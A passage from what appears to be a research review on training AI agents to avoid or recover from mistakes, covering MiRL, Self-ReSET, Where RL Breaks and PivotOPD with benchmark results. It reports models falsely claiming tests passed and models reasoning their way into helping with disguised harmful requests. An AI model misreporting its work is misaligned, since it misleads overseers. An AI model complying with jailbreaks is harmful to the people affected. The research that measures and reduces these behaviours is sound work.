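Tian and colleagues tested four of the eight types of mistakes on 20 new starting points each, with 16 samples per starting point. The mistakes became 43 to 57 percent less frequent on average. False claims about tests fell from 26.7 to 8.1 percent as measured by the judge used in training, and from 29.8 to 11.7 percent as measured by a second judge, so the model probably didn't just learn to satisfy the first one.

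They compared the result with TMax-4B, a version of the same model trained with test results as the only reward. TMax-4B made false claims in 22.5 percent of samples according to the first judge and 28.4 percent according to the second, almost the same as before that training. It also printed binary files as text about five times as often as the untrained model.

MiRL didn't reduce how often the model printed binary files, which stayed at about 5 percent. The model seldom repeated this mistake even from a state where it had once made it. At a rate of 5 percent, 44 percent of groups of 16 would not contain the mistake, so rebuilding the state doesn't guarantee frequent practice on a mistake that was partly due to chance.

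On Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 100 command-line tasks, MiRL scored 51.8 percent and TMax-4B scored 47.4. MiRL used 35 percent as many rollouts as TMax-4B, including those for finding the mistakes, though TMax-4B's total is an estimate from its published settings. Tian and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its score on this benchmark, as TMax's developers had, so both scores are probably somewhat too high. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two models were roughly equal. MiRL scored 21.3 percent and TMax-4B 20.6, and sixteen further evaluations gave 21.1 percent for MiRL and 20.2 for TMax-4B, with standard errors of about 0.6 points.

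The ablations added one part of the method at a time, always with 189 environments:

| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments, from the beginning | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| Environments with the mistakes, from the beginning | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| The same environments, from just before the mistake | 45.3% | 18.0% |
| The same, with a reward for avoiding the mistake | 51.8% | 21.3% |

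Choosing environments where the mistakes occurred made training harder, and the share of groups in which every run failed rose from 27.3 to 42.9 percent. Starting just before the mistake added 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench Lite, but most of that gain made up for the loss from choosing those environments. Together, the two changes added 1.9 points over random environments, while the extra reward added 6.5.

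The ablation doesn't show what the extra reward would do in runs that start from the beginning. The closest comparison is a method in which a judge scored whole runs against a list of criteria and test results also counted toward the reward. It reached 47.6 percent on random environments. Each recipe was trained only once, so luck could account for some of these differences.

### Returning from unsafe reasoning to a safe answer

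MiRL starts just before a mistake, so the update can make the mistake itself less likely, whereas *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts just after one. The reasoning models it trains can reason their way into helping with harmful requests, including disguised ones.

During training, a separate guard model labels each token of the reasoning as safe or unsafe. If it labels two tokens in a row unsafe, the trainer cuts the reasoning at the first of them and saves the opening in a store. The store holds 256 openings and drops the oldest when full, so the openings stay close to what the current model would write. New groups of 16 rollouts start from these openings when any are available, and from ordinary requests otherwise.

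For a harmful request, a rollout earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe. Half of the 3,000 training requests are harmless, and for those the answer must also not be a refusal, because otherwise the model could earn full reward by refusing everything.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning (DAPO) and with RECAP, which uses a fixed set of flawed openings prepared before training. The table shows how often each model gave a safe answer to disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark.

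| Model | Untrained | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

The harmful requests used in training were direct, but the improvement carried over to disguised ones. Self-ReSET's advantage was less consistent on direct requests. The Qwen-7B model answered 85.1 percent of one set safely after training with Self-ReSET and 86.1 percent after DAPO. Mathematics scores held steady, and the models still answered at least 96 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

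In a more direct test of recovery, each model had to continue from its own complete unsafe reasoning. Qwen3-8B reached a safe answer 81.1 percent of the time after Self-ReSET, compared with 40.6 percent after either DAPO or RECAP and 2.8 percent before training. The Qwen-7B model did so only 39.7 percent of the time after Self-ReSET. When harmful intent entered the reasoning gradually, the two DeepSeek models gave safe answers only 23.5 and 37 percent of the time after Self-ReSET, and no more than 3 percent after DAPO.

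The method can train only on unsafe reasoning that the guard flags. In a check of 2,935 openings, with GPT-4o as the reference judge, 94.2 percent of the guard's flags were correct, but it missed 904 of the unsafe openings, or about 35 percent. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a rollout can earn full reward even if its reasoning contains harmful material.

### When practice from a bad state can help

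Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, studied how ordinary reinforcement learning affects bad states, which they identified by searching a model's answers for short phrases that predict failure, such as "Let's recheck". For OLMo2-1B on school-level mathematics, answers with these phrases were correct 24 percent of the time, versus 44 percent for other answers. Over 210 training steps, accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.2 to 47 percent, but the share of answers that entered these states stayed between 5 and 7 percent. The success rate after entering them rose only in step with overall accuracy.

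This doesn't show that practice from such states would fail, because Wang and Chen always started from the question. Whether it can work depends on how often continuations succeed. The calculation is the same as for rare failures, with successes now the rare event:

| Success rate from the bad state | Mixed groups, G = 16 | Rollouts for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 14 |
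| 5% | 56% | 59 |
| 1% | 15% | 299 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

A 24 percent success rate would leave plenty to learn from, but that average may combine states from which the model usually succeeds with states from which it never does. More practice from a state where it never succeeds can't help, so the trainer has to supply the missing skill, start from an earlier state or reward a smaller step. Chai and colleagues take the last approach: when a model rarely completes a task, they reward single actions that match an expert's, then train on longer stretches as the model improves.

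To try to supply the missing skill, Wang and Chen used the failure phrases to find 35 million tokens of related text in pretraining data, continued pretraining on it, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 0 to 49.9 percent on answers that mentioned the inverse of a matrix A, and from 0 to 62.1 percent on answers that took a certain derivative step. It rose by only one or two points on answers with phrases about rechecking. Wang and Chen suggest that text can teach a definite operation directly, whereas rechecking helps only if the model can tell what went wrong.

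These numbers probably overstate the repair. The matrix phrase appeared in 56 answers before and 2,219 afterward, so many of the later answers may have involved different problems. In the OLMo2-1B experiment, pretraining on unrelated text raised success from the failure states about as much as pretraining on the targeted text did. Overall accuracy was 38.2 percent with the targeted text, 36.2 percent with the unrelated text and 37.4 percent with neither, and results varied by about a percentage point between runs. Continued pretraining is a plausible way to add a missing operation, but the evidence that it repaired these states is weak.

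### Preventing a mistake or recovering from it

*PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured prevention and recovery separately in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands to carry out tasks such as heating an egg. A program with full knowledge of the household can calculate the shortest way to finish a task from any point. An action counts as a pivotal mistake if it makes that route longer or the task impossible. Qwen3-8B failed 111 of 140 tasks, and 72 of those failures contained a pivotal mistake.

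He and colleagues replayed these 72 runs from the first pivotal mistake:

| Change to the replay | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Model chooses again at the turn of the mistake | 7% |
| Correct action at the turn of the mistake | 59% |
| Mistake left in place, correct actions for the next two turns | 58% |

A little guidance after the mistake helped almost as much as preventing it. Letting the model choose again didn't help, because the model gave the wrong action a median probability of 0.999. MiRL starts its attempts just before a mistake, and from a state like this they would hardly vary.

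They show why reinforcement learning struggles here by treating the next action as a single choice. If the model takes the useful action a* with probability p(a*), and training weights each sampled action by a signal w, the average update to the score that determines a*'s probability is

p(a*) × (w(a*) − average of w)

A sampled action b changes this score by w(b) × (1 − p(a*)) if b is a*, and by −w(b) × p(a*) otherwise. Averaging these changes over the model's choices gives the formula. If only a* earns a reward of 1, the average update is 0.25 when p(a*) is 0.5, but about 0.001 when p(a*) is 0.001.

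PivotOPD avoids this problem by using a teacher model to identify a better action. To teach the student to prevent the mistake, it makes the student more likely to choose that action at the turn where the mistake occurs. To teach the student to recover, it shows the student a good next action after the mistake, has it respond with that hint, and then trains it to give the same response without the hint. The size of the recovery update depends on how often the student takes the useful action with the hint, so the update doesn't vanish when the student would almost never find that action alone.

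He and colleagues then had each model continue from the 72 mistakes without help. The untrained model completed 8.3 percent of the replays, and standard distillation, which trains on a teacher signal at every turn, raised this to 20.3 percent. Prevention training alone raised it to 45.8 percent, so learning better actions at the turn of a mistake evidently also helped the model afterward. Combining prevention and recovery training raised it to 72.7 percent.

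The effect on overall reliability also depends on how often the mistakes occur. If an agent makes such a mistake in 10 percent of its runs, raising recovery from 8.3 to 72.7 percent would cut the resulting failures from 9.2 to 2.7 percent of all runs. Without better recovery, the agent would have to make the mistake in only 3 percent of runs to reach the same failure rate. For mistakes that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, only prevention helps.

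In a separate test with a smaller student, adding recovery training to prevention training raised the final ALFWorld score only from 72.5 to 73.7 percent. Recovery training alone gave 64.7 percent. The gain may be small because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to recover from, although the prevention-only version also used a much stronger prevention signal. On WebShop, a simulated online store, adding recovery training raised the best validation score by 21.5 points.

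Recovery training becomes much slower when it covers more than one turn. On ALFWorld, practicing the first turn after a mistake added 7.8 percent to the time per training step, while practicing two turns added 89.5 percent because the trainer had to replay earlier actions to rebuild the environment. For long software tasks, He and colleagues used only prevention, applied to the final action of one failed run per group. This raised the share of issues resolved on SWE-Bench Verified by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for standard distillation.
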